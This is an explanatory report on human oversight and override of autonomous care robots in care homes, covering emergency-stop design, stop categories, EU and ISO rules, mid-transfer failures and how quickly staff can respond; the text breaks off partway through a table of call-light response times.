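# Human oversight of autonomous care robots in care homes and the right to override them

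## Care robots in care homes, and what oversight and override mean

A care robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves or speaks with some independence while it helps the residents or staff of a care home. Care homes include nursing homes, assisted living and memory care units for people with dementia. The robots carry meals and laundry, clean floors, hold conversations, monitor bedrooms and help staff move residents. Care homes and robot makers usually cite staff shortages as the reason for using them. In Japan, *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) found that 64.0% of the special nursing homes surveyed in late 2025 were short of staff.

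Even in Japan, most care providers have no robot. Fukuoka Prefecture surveyed care providers of every kind in October and November 2025 (*介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*). Of the 1,386 that replied, 18.6% had care robots in place, another 8.9% had them partly in place, and 58.2% had none and no stated plan for any. Only 16.9% of the prefecture's providers replied, and those with robots may have been more willing to do so, so the true share with robots could well be lower.

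Oversight means watching a robot while being able to understand what it is doing and step in. An override is a human action that stops or redirects the robot, reverses what it has done, or sets aside its output. A home can arrange both on paper by naming a supervisor, but the oversight is nominal if that supervisor could not prevent harm in practice, perhaps because she is two floors away or has never learned how to stop the robot. In practice, a home has to work out how few staff it can have on duty before its oversight becomes nominal.

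### What each kind of robot can do to a person

Companion robots talk, sing, play games and gesture. Most of the harm they can do comes through speech, such as by giving a wrong answer about a medicine or frightening a resident. Those on wheels can also trip someone. Some are already in routine use. On 17 April 2026 the Australian provider mecwacare and the maker Andromeda Robotics announced that they had placed 22 humanoid companions named Abi across mecwacare's 22 homes in Victoria. The homes have more than 1,500 residents, or roughly 70 per robot, according to mecwacare's release, *Australia's largest rollout of humanoid companion robots transforms aged care* (2026). According to the same release, 74% of staff report less agitation among residents, but that figure comes from Andromeda's internal research and is weak evidence that the robots reduce agitation.

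It is less clear how much Abi does unaided. FutureFive Australia mentions an "autonomous setting" for navigation and activities in the newer model. According to MassRobotics' *Meet Abi the Bubble Blowing Startup Robot Bringing Fun to Senior Homes*, that model can learn a building and drive around it alone, and AI models generate its speech. But its dances are scripted, staff manage it from an app, Andromeda's own employees are closely involved early in each deployment, and the company still treats semi-autonomy as a goal. Abi probably drives and talks by itself, while people decide when it does so and with whom.

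Abi is also the subject of a trial in the United States, where nursing researchers at UC Davis plan to follow up to 25 residents for a year in the memory care unit of Eskaton Village, near Sacramento, observing daily life without intervening. They ask whether a robot could ease agitation while staff are caring for others, especially in the evening, when there are fewer staff and emotional needs are greater. A robot used this way would be working with residents who have dementia when the fewest people could step in.

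In a German pilot, the care provider Evangelische Heimstiftung has tested Navel, a 72-centimetre talking robot, in two homes since late 2023. *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that Navel cannot move around by itself and that activity staff started its sessions and were always present during them. Sessions typically lasted 10 to 30 minutes, and residents could leave at any time. The pilot found no measurable relief in workload, and staff often spent extra time on the robot. Close oversight was achievable, but it took up staff time that managers might have hoped to save.

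Delivery and cleaning robots move through corridors where frail people walk, and they can knock someone over, run over a foot or block a doorway. They do the most unaided of any kind of care-home robot, since they drive whole routes with nobody beside them. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Robot lahko dviguje tovor, ne more pa nadomestiti človeške topline*, describes robots that take dirty laundry away and bring it back clean, and others that load meal trays onto a trolley and send it up by lift to a second robot, which takes the trays to the rooms. Four Slovenian homes are now introducing robots.

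Monitoring systems use bedroom sensors to detect that someone has fallen or left the bed, and then alert a carer. They never touch anyone, and the usual harm is a missed alarm, or so many false ones that staff stop going to look. They monitor continuously without help, but a person has to do everything that follows the alert. Public money has helped to make them routine in Japan. The 2024 fee revision introduced a supplement for providers that install such devices and keep improving their work, and loosened staffing rules for some homes that use technology, according to the summary by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業（案）*.

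Robots that touch, lift or walk with residents can drop or crush them. Fukuoka's survey has separate questions on robots for transfers, moving around and bathing, so these are established categories in Japanese care. Most are powered aids with a carer at the controls. Delo also lists taking residents to physiotherapy among the jobs robots now do.

Humanoids that might one day handle people unaided are mostly still in trials. ICT&health's *Zorgprofessional wordt trainer van humanoïde robot* (2026) reports that humanoids are cautiously being introduced into care, where they push medicine carts, support lifting work and make night rounds, though they still struggle in unstructured surroundings. The Japanese operator Charm Care has used a humanoid named cinnamon experimentally since July 2026, according to a press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare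 Business Model* (2026). At a Tokyo care home, the humanoid D1 recognised spoken commands and handed over objects, but HK01 reported in *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁* that its arm shook and it repeatedly spilled water when pouring from a jug. The best results elsewhere are much better. The company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, as Market Business News noted in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Those tasks were tidying, folding towels and making beds, which leave far more room for a failed attempt than lifting a frail adult does.

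### The people behind an autonomous robot

Some of these machines depend on a human operator whom residents may never notice. Owners of the home robot NEO can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar tasks, according to Market Business News. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a robot in an Italian hospital that can stand in for a doctor working remotely, fetch water or guide patients.

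The fullest account from inside a care home is *Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, Vallès-Peris and Domènech, 2026). It follows Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, through its first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona in spring 2023. The engineers mapped the dining hall, left, and came back twice. After that, a carer scripted Temi's dialogue live from a distance, dealt with its glitches and rephrased residents' questions for it. When carers were busy with other work, the robot did little for long periods.

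One morning that carer switched Temi on and went to work in another part of the building. A few minutes later a colleague radioed her to come and turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following someone around the room and ignoring commands. Nobody was hurt, but the robot kept going while the colleague, who could see the fault, waited for the carer. It is unclear from the account why the colleague didn't turn it off herself. Perhaps she did not know how to use the switch, or thought the robot was somebody else's job.

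### Who is in the building

On a weekday, many people in a care home might notice a robot doing something wrong. Care workers wash, dress, feed and move residents, and nurses give medicines and treat wounds. Activity staff, cleaners, kitchen workers, therapists and relatives come and go, and a manager is usually on site. At the Barcelona home, six care workers rotated by shift around the robot, one nurse was responsible for monitoring it, and a social worker came once a week. But few people in a care home know the robot well. Care work also takes both hands, so someone halfway through moving a resident from bed to chair cannot let go to deal with a robot in the corridor.

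At night, the kitchen, office and activity staff have gone home. A few carers answer bells, turn people in bed and help them to the toilet, often behind closed doors, and in some homes the nurse is on call rather than in the building. Residents still get up, some of them confused and unsteady. Quiet corridors suit delivery robots because there are few people to avoid, but that also means few people are there to see a collision.

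### Four forms of override

Stopping halts the robot's movement or speech. It is the fastest form of override, and in principle anyone within reach can do it, though stopping can be dangerous when the robot is supporting someone's weight.

Redirecting a robot means changing what it does while it keeps running. A carer might send it down another corridor, lower its speed or take manual control. Redirecting takes more knowledge than stopping, because the carer has to know which commands the robot accepts and what each will do.

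A carer can disregard a system's advice without pressing a button. For example, if a monitoring screen shows a resident safely in bed but the carer hears a thud, she can go and look. She needs time to check and enough confidence in her own judgement to act against the display.

Withdrawal means removing the robot from an activity, a time of day or the home altogether. It is slow and usually a manager's decision, but it ends the current fault and prevents the next one. The Barcelona staff withdrew Temi in stages. In the weekly music session, the organiser had to stand beside the robot to operate it and could no longer hold residents' hands, so the home stopped using it there. Later, it spent most of its time switched off at the back of the room.

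A care home can be good at one form of oversight and bad at another. For example, carers who would press a robot's stop button without hesitation may have no say over whether it runs again the next day.

### Approving each action, or supervising and intervening

Robotics researchers commonly define autonomy by how far a robot can sense its surroundings, plan and act towards a goal without external control. The same robot can be more autonomous in some functions than in others. Abi, for example, drives itself but performs scripted dances.

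A person can control an autonomous function in two basic ways. They can approve each action before the robot takes it, or they can watch the robot act and be ready to intervene. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) calls the second arrangement supervisory control. If the carer is called away in a busy home, a robot that needs approval waits, which can delay a resident's lunch, while a supervised robot carries on unwatched.

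Requiring a person to approve each action suits rare and weighty actions, such as starting to lift someone, but cannot work for a delivery robot that adjusts its steering many times a second. Carers may also want robots to have less autonomy than engineers can give them. *Heteromated Decision-Making* (Paluch, Aal and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops in which one expert said that robot autonomy "might even be a problem" when a carer and a robot lead an exercise class together, because the carer is supposed to be in control.

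### Two accounts of real oversight

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where diplomats agreed that humans should keep such control but disagreed about what it meant. Some argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others held that commanders could exercise control earlier, by planning where and when a weapon operates. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) accept that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance. They doubt that following a procedure guarantees meaningful control, and they propose two necessary conditions for it.

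Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have changed its behaviour in the right way if the facts had been different. The two philosophers give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. The relevant reasons may come from designers or lawmakers as well as the operator. The philosophers add that a service robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop.

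The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person must understand both. If programmers know a machine's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine, nobody meets the condition.

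Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if she has all of the following:

- **Causal power:** she can make a difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option".
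- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies to choose what to do.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it through, which requires attention and a clear head.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest outweighs that.

In their analysis, exhaustion weakens every condition on this list except causal power, while time pressure weakens causal power and knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study involving a drone crash, offers some experimental support for a link between causal power and knowledge. Overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable as well as less causally involved. Intentions are harder to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, which is a concern where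 a home adds robot supervision to an already full shift.

Neither account sets a threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and say the required degree depends on the context.

### One delivery robot, at noon and at night

Suppose a robot of the kind Delo describes is carrying meal trays down a bedroom corridor. Its sensor has drifted, so it no longer detects low objects such as the foot of someone in a reclining chair.

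A delivery robot that would not stop for a resident's foot fails the tracking condition, because the foot matters more than a punctual lunch. Months of deliveries without an accident would not show that the robot meets the condition. At the Barcelona home, fixed seating and timetables kept Temi's map accurate, while even small changes to the furniture could upset its navigation. A delivery robot's clean record in such a building may be due to the routine, much as the classifier's accuracy was due to the snow. The home could test the robot by putting an object of foot height in its path. It could also run the robot only while residents are in the dining room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for that kind of remedy, citing separate lanes for self-driving cars as an example.

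Tracing depends on who knows about the drift. The maker's engineer may know that the sensor needs regular calibration and assume that the home does it. The manager knows that the family will come to her after an injury but has never heard of calibration. Telling her about it would largely solve the problem.

A carer in the corridor at noon has causal power if the stop button works, is within reach and she is allowed to press it. Her knowledge is the weak point, because the robot has stopped for obstacles every day she has worked with it and she has no reason to expect it to fail this time. Sterz and colleagues discuss this as automation bias, in which people rely on an automated system instead of checking for themselves, and note that it is especially likely when the system works reliably. Her self-control depends on whether she is free or is supporting a resident on each arm. Her intentions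 are also strained if stopping the robot means carrying thirty trays herself.

At three in the morning the same robot is moving laundry, and the only carer on the floor is washing a resident behind a closed door. She does not know what the robot is doing unless it raises an alarm, and she cannot stop it unless she carries a remote stop. If the rota names her as the robot's supervisor, she oversees it in name only, however well trained and willing she is.

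The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about that night shift. If the sensor were repaired and a manager understood the machine, the robot could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions with nobody in the corridor. The carer would still be an ineffective overseer by Sterz and colleagues' test. Meeting the first set of conditions seems good enough for a slow, light robot in an empty service passage, since people would control it through the limits they set beforehand. It is much less convincing where a confused resident may step out of a bedroom in the dark, because those limits would then work only if someone had foreseen that she might.

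## How a care robot is stopped, and when stopping is dangerous

Pressing the emergency stop on a delivery robot typically opens a pair of electrical contacts. The robot can move only while current flows through both, so a broken wire has the same effect as a press. A safety controller, separate from the computer that plans the route, detects the break and sends a signal to the motor drives. The robot slows or coasts to a stop, and its brakes close if it has any. The button stays down until someone twists it or pulls it out.

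A robot keeps moving for some distance after someone presses the stop button. Schneider Electric, in *Definitions*, warns users of its industrial drives to keep everyone out of a machine's working zone while it coasts to a stop. A factory can fence off that zone, but a care home cannot clear its corridors, so its robots have to be slow and light enough to do no harm while stopping.

### Which stops a home can rely on

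An emergency stop is a control that a person uses to halt a robot when there is actual or impending danger. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and that the stop work at all times and override the robot's other functions.

A protective stop is a halt that the robot's own safety system triggers, for example when a bumper touches a leg or a laser scanner detects someone ahead. The delivery robot with the drifting sensor could no longer stop itself for anything as low as a person's foot, although its emergency stop still worked.

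Staff also need an ordinary way to end a job. A normal stop brings the robot to rest and then cuts power to its motors. Some robots also have an operational stop, which leaves the motors powered so work can resume quickly. Many robots also pause when someone taps a screen or says "stop".

Engineers build a robot's pause icon and red button very differently, though to a carer they may seem to do the same thing. On the industrial robots in ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, emergency and protective stops have dedicated safety inputs. Engineers grade such functions from performance level a to e under the standard ISO 13849-1. At level d, they expect fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* gives level d for the emergency stop on the company's robot arm and for a protective stop that checks whether the arm is standing still. The emergency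 stop also has a duplicated structure, so a single fault should not disable it. A care home can ask its robot's maker for the same information.

It would be hard to give a spoken command a rating like that, because the microphone, the speech recognition and the robot's main software all have to work when something else has already gone wrong. A television may drown out a weak voice, and a resident may be unable to find the word she needs. A touchscreen is more reliable, but it often depends on the robot's main computer, which may be what has frozen. In the Barcelona home, Temi was already ignoring commands, so it would probably have ignored a command to stop.

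Designers can still offer a voice stop as an extra. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes MammoBot, a research prototype with two arms that support patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. The patient or the radiographer can halt the arms by voice, and the operator's screen also has stop controls. The arms then stay still while the system keeps monitoring. A separate hardware emergency stop disables the motors. The team calls the spoken command a protective stop, even though a person triggers it, so a home comparing products should ask what triggers each stop rather than rely on its name.

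The voice stop is valuable because the patient's arms are resting on the robot and she may be unable to reach a button. A resident in bed may have the same difficulty. But voice is the least dependable way to stop the robot, so it is risky for a home to rely on it alone.

The MammoBot team also found that many hazards came from bad timing or from someone misreading the system's state, with no broken part involved. A robot can look the same whether it is paused, in an emergency stop or waiting for a door to open. A carer who mistakes one state for another may put her hands where the robot is about to move.

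### Three ways to stop a motor

Any of these stops can act on the motors in different ways. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* sets out:

- **Category 0:** the machine's control system removes power from the motors immediately. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop, because only friction and any mechanical brakes slow the machine.
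- **Category 1:** the motors bring the machine to rest under power, and the control system then removes the power.
- **Category 2:** the motors bring the machine to rest and stay powered afterwards.

Stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping a machine when there is danger, but category 2 is not, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor. This is presumably because a motor that still has power can start again if its controller fails. The US standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* recommends category 1 for emergencies.

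For a wheeled robot in a corridor, category 1 usually seems better because the robot brakes in a straight line, whereas one that loses power may roll on or veer, especially on a ramp. But category 1 depends on the drive electronics for the last second or so, and they may be what has failed, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power even if the robot has not stopped.

A carer cannot tell from the button which stop category it triggers. On ABB's robots, the installer can set both the emergency stop and the protective stop to category 0 or category 1. Two robots that look identical could so stop differently, and staff will only know if someone has told or shown them.

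### What European law asks of the design

The fullest legal rules on stopping are in Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation. Makers must put controls where a person can operate them "without hesitation or loss of time". An emergency stop must be clearly visible, quick to reach, and work in every operating mode.

By law, an emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The robot need not freeze completely, because the stop may trigger safeguard movements where necessary, such as opening a gripper or backing away from a trapped hand.

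Emergency stops must back up other protection, not replace it. A maker cannot leave out the sensor that detects feet and rely on a carer to press the button instead. A delivery robot that is safe only when somebody is standing next to it has a design fault, and adding staff to a thin night shift would only partly make up for that.

Some robots may lawfully have no emergency stop. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures the danger requires. It also exempts portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand. A light companion robot might qualify if its ordinary stop is just as fast, so a home should check that a robot has an emergency stop before writing procedures that tell staff to press it.

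Releasing the emergency stop must never restart the robot, only make it possible for someone to restart it deliberately. After other kinds of stop, a robot in automatic mode is allowed to restart by itself if this creates no hazard. A delivery robot can therefore wait for a resident to pass and then drive on. If she falls in front of it, the carer who kneels beside her should press the emergency stop even though the robot is already standing still, because otherwise it may set off again as soon as its sensors register a clear path.

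Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. Two people steering a robot at once could give it conflicting commands, but stop commands don't conflict with each other. An engineer might therefore have sole control of the steering from a tablet while any carer, cook or visitor nearby can still stop the robot. By this principle, the colleague who saw Temi misbehaving should have been able to stop it without waiting for the carer who was running it.

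Stop controls must also stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if left running. In the Slovenian meal deliveries, stopping only the upstairs robot could leave trolleys arriving with nothing to receive them.

At night, the rule on warnings may matter as much as the stop button. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a suitable sound or light signal that people can easily notice. A carer behind a closed door would not see a lamp flashing in the corridor, so she would need a loud alarm or one sent to a device she carries.

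### Halfway from the bed to the wheelchair

Suppose a future robot, working without a carer at the controls, has lifted a resident clear of the bed with one arm under her back and the other under her thighs. The wheelchair is a metre away. She cannot stand, and one carer is beside her when something goes wrong.

A safe state is one in which a robot can remain without endangering anyone. A delivery robot is usually in a safe state when it is switched off and clear of doors and stairs. A lifting robot is in one only when the bed or wheelchair is supporting the resident's weight. Stopping it partway through a transfer is tolerable only briefly, if at all.

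Cutting the power, as in a category 0 stop, ends all movement driven by the motors. If the robot is lifting a resident and has spring brakes that clamp its joints when power fails, the arms lock and hold her where she is. Without such brakes, the arms sag and she falls. Locked arms can also hurt her, because an arm that was pressing on her ribs keeps pressing, and the motors can't move it away without power.

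Holding position under power, as in a category 2 stop, avoids the drop and lets the carer choose the next move. This works well if the wheelchair has rolled away, because the danger comes from continuing the movement. But if the resident is slipping out of the robot's arms, holding still won't stop her slipping. Holding also depends on the motors and controller, one of which may have caused the problem.

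When a robot is moving a resident from her bed to a wheelchair, lowering her is simple while she is still over the bed. If she is over the gap between the two, lowering her would put her on the floor, which is undignified and means lifting her again, though it is much better than her falling there. If she is only halfway over the wheelchair, she could come down on an armrest. Either the robot or the carer has to know what is underneath her.

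Finishing the move would take a few seconds and leave her properly seated. That makes sense if the battery is low or the network has dropped out while the arms and sensors still work. But if the robot has misjudged where the wheelchair is, finishing the move would injure her.

The right response depends on what has failed and where the resident is. A reasonable default would be for the robot to hold still briefly while the carer decides whether to move her back, lower her or continue, and for the power to be cut only if the motors themselves are hurting her. A single red button doesn't allow that choice, so the robot would need separate controls for moving it slowly by hand, and the carer would need to have practised with them.

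European Union rules require that lifting machinery not let a load creep dangerously or fall freely, even if the power fails or the operator stops operating it. If a machine lifts people, its acceleration and braking must not put them at risk. A robot whose arms sag when the power fails would break the first rule, and one that halts violently would break the second. Neither rule covers how long a resident may hang in locked arms or who gets her down.

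### A graduated handover

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, use the same transfer to argue that withdrawing a robot's permission to act is different from physically stopping it. Withdrawing permission halfway through the move, if that simply halts the robot, may cause the very injury that the safety system exists to prevent. Their paper is a preprint from the company Wybe Labs. It proposes that a robot in trouble should go through these steps:

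1. The robot loses its full authorisation and switches to a fallback mode with reduced abilities.
2. It slows down and does only what is needed to reach a safe intermediate state.
3. It completes the current action as far as that state, for example by returning the resident to a supported position.
4. It calls a qualified person to take over, and reports its condition and what triggered the call.
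5. If nobody can take over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
6. After a collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from its permitted area, it may have to make a category 0 stop at once, whatever it is doing.

The first five steps are in a sensible order, because the robot puts the resident somewhere safe before anyone has to arrive. The last step, cutting the power, is dangerous if the robot is still holding her, because it could drop her or lock its arms around her. Excessive force is one of the most likely things to go wrong during a hold, so an emergency stop may be needed at exactly that moment. Eide and Holt write only that such a stop "may" be required, and they leave the choice of stop category to risk assessment. For a robot that lifts people, the assessment would have to settle that choice before the first transfer.

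Nobody has shown that the handover works. Eide and Holt report no trials or simulations, and they set no time limits for the steps. They also leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs a safety rating like an emergency stop's. Without one, the whole sequence could depend on software no more reliable than the pause icon.

The proposal also depends on staffing, since somebody has to answer the call. Eide and Holt propose that each robot's authorisation specify that person's qualifications, the longest acceptable wait and what happens if nobody suitable is available. They also discuss having a human supervise the resident's dignity throughout every wheelchair transfer, in which case someone would already be in the room. But a home may have bought the robot so that one carer can do a transfer that used to take two. She would then have to understand the fault, steady the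 resident and take over the controls at the same time. If she cannot, the handover will not work. Eide and Holt make a similar point about monitoring systems, which they say give "only nominal protection" if they detect a problem but respond slowly.

MammoBot has a much easier handover. When the imaging is finished or someone ends the session early, its arms soften for the few seconds until staff take over. The patient described by Stefanakos and colleagues is sitting in her wheelchair, so she loses some support for her posture but does not fall. The same response would be disastrous for a resident being held in the air. Even MammoBot's design is at an early stage. It has been tested on a 50-kilogram mannequin and demonstrated on a member of the research team.

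### Robots that fall when the power goes

A robot that balances on two legs falls when it is switched off, whereas one on a broad wheeled base stays upright. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, described this difference at a conference covered in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Engineers call the balancing kind dynamically stable because its control system has to keep correcting its posture.

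A humanoid robot that balances on legs will fall in a category 0 stop, which cuts its power immediately. If it is leaning over a bed at the time, it could land on the person in it. A better sequence would be to step back, kneel or sit down, and then cut the power. That takes several seconds of working control, which the robot may not have if the fault is in its balance. In a factory, people can keep out of falling range, but a robot that hands a resident a cup has to be within arm's reach of her. For now, a humanoid on a stable wheeled base looks like the safer choice for a care home.

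ISO is developing a safety standard for balancing robots, but it won't cover those in care homes. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots in other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. According to Franklin, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028.

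### Power cuts and freeing a trapped person

A robot can also lose power or its network connection without anyone pressing a button. Under the Machinery Regulation, losing or regaining either one must not create a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and any stop command already given must still take effect. For example, a remotely controlled robot that loses Wi-Fi in a corridor should not keep rolling, and it should not lurch forward when the signal returns.

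Halting is usually the simplest way to meet that requirement, but a robot that stops in front of a fire door can block the exit, and brakes that lock without power make it hard to push away. The same brakes can pin a person against a wall or leave a resident suspended in the air. Staff therefore need a manual release, such as a lever that frees the wheels or joints.

Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation does not expressly require a manual release on every robot. Its closest requirement is that the instructions cover, where applicable, how to free a blocked machine and the means for "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". It must also be possible to discharge any energy left in the machine's circuits without risk to people.

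A manual release can be dangerous. Freeing the brake on a raised arm lets the arm drop, so someone has to take the resident's weight first. If one person must support the resident while another works the lever, a carer working alone cannot get the resident down, no matter how quickly they stop the robot. A home could test this with a weighted dummy before deciding how many staff must be present for a transfer.

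### What ISO 13482 covers

The main international safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482, whose current edition is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people, including robots designed to touch people, and sets requirements for stopping, restarting and stability. It excludes toys, industrial robots, flying and water-borne robots, robots faster than 20 kilometres an hour, and robots that count as medical devices. The medical device exclusion could matter a great deal for a robot that lifts residents, depending on how its maker classifies it.

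When the 2014 edition came out, there were also no complete, internationally recognised data on how hard a robot can hit someone before it causes pain or injury, a gap that particularly affects frail people. ISO suggested that later editions might include better figures for groups such as elderly people. Until such data exist, a maker can follow the standard and still not know how much force would break an 88-year-old's wrist.

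In mid-2026, ISO still listed its revision of the 2014 edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft in the approval phase. It does not appear to have published the revision since, so the 2014 edition remains current.

The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 would change the scope considerably. It adds clauses on cybersecurity, robots that use lifts, and moving a robot in an emergency. The first two matter for delivery robots in homes with several floors. The draft excludes cleaning robots and driverless industrial trucks that have their own standards, so a home with several kinds of robot may find that no single standard covers them all. One of the standards the draft relies on uses the speed of approaching body parts to decide where safeguards should go. Under the draft, makers who use those figures must consider whether they suit elderly people.

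The draft also drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them. The maker of a robot that carries residents to physiotherapy can follow the 2014 edition today, but the new edition will have no such requirements if the final text matches the draft.

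## How quickly an override must come

An override protects a resident only if it takes effect before the injury happens. The time to harm runs from the start of a fault to the injury it would cause. The response time runs from the start of the fault to the moment a human override takes effect, and it is a sum:

**response time = detecting + alerting + noticing + deciding + reaching + stopping**

An override takes as long as all of its steps combined. The robot or a sensor has to detect the fault and raise an alert. A person then has to notice the alert, decide what to do and get to the robot or its controls, and the robot has to come to rest. The override is faster if a carer sees the fault herself and needs no alert, and faster still if she carries a remote stop. If a hazard can cause harm before these steps are complete, oversight of it is only nominal, because nobody can stop the robot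 in time.

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) adds up the times a factory worker needs to perceive a robot's movement, decide and move a hand to the stop button. The total has to be less than d/v, the distance between robot and person divided by the robot's speed. A worker can also wrongly decide that a movement is harmless, so the paper defines the risk as the probability of a late response plus the probability of a wrong decision. In the model, a worker needs stronger evidence of danger before pressing the button if stopping the robot causes problems, for example because managers want the production line to keep moving. The same applies to a carer who would have to carry the lunch trays herself if she stopped the robot.

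### Reaction and stopping times

Laboratory reaction times are very short, mostly because the people in the experiments were expecting trouble. Helander and his colleagues asked nine men to press an emergency button whenever a robot arm overshot its target, and the men took between 0.25 and 0.4 seconds. The same paper describes an earlier Japanese test in which people pressed a control to raise a robot arm and it came towards them instead. They hit the stop after 0.53 seconds on average, and a slow reaction, two standard deviations above the average, took 1.42 seconds. Moving the hand accounts for the smallest part of the reaction time. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) reports that this movement took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds for twelve young men who had each practised twenty times with a button on a controller they were holding.

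People react to a robot's errors far more slowly when they have other things to do. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed customers' reactions to 43 errors, such as a missing capsule. The first visible reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after a customer could have recognised the error. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few reactions must have been very slow. Customers looked at their phones in 38% of the interactions. In a laboratory study, *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), people reacted on average almost exactly when an error began.

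Neither figure transfers directly to a care home. Little was at stake in the hallway, and the timing ended at a smile or a frown, which is easier than an override. But a carer in a corridor is probably busier than somebody waiting for coffee, so 19 seconds is a more realistic guess than half a second.

Operators can take longer to decide whether to intervene than to notice a problem. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds after a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Experienced participants also gave the robot time to recover on its own. Waiting is sensible with a stuck delivery robot, but the same habit would be dangerous with a robot that is holding someone.

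Better signals from the robot help people interrupt it slightly sooner. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people had to interrupt a robot when it made a mistake. They did so 9.5 seconds after it started its task when its eyes displayed more information, and 10.3 seconds after it started when its eyes displayed less.

The machine itself usually adds about half a second. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses 0.4 seconds as the time a robot arm needs to stop when its power is cut, though a controlled stop was quicker. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) allows 0.1 seconds for another arm to react to a stop signal and 0.43 seconds for it to stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 85 centimetres in those 0.53 seconds, so a resident can walk into a robot that is already stopping. Stopping times for wheeled robots will vary with their weight and the floor.

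### How long staff take to come

If nobody is beside the robot, most of the response time is the wait for someone to reach it. Hardly anyone has measured how long care home staff take to reach a faulty robot, so the best available guide is how long they take to answer call bells and fall alarms.

Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, timed call lights with a stopwatch in a 300-bed home in New York State. They chose this home partly because residents and families had complained about slow responses, and they timed calls only around daytime meals, so their figures may be worse than usual. The home's managers expected a response within five minutes. Care assistants asked one caller in ten to wait while they finished with someone else, and in about 3% of cases they then forgot to come back.

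Bayen, Nickels and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, put cameras in the bedrooms of 66 people with dementia in six Californian memory care homes. For the first two months, the system recorded falls without alerting anyone. For the last four, it phoned staff as soon as it detected a fall. Some of its authors work for the company that makes the system. Vlaeyen, Deschodt and colleagues (2013), in *Fall incidents unraveled*, also filmed falls, but only those of three residents in Belgium.

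The fastest responses come from a hospital. *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* (Balaguera, Wise and colleagues, 2017) tested a sensor pad on a 35-bed ward in Massachusetts. The pad alerted nurses' phones when a patient began to leave the bed.

| What staff were responding to | Number timed | Typical wait | Long waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call lights, New York nursing home, daytime | 201 | Mean 9 min, median about 5 min | Up to 20 min |
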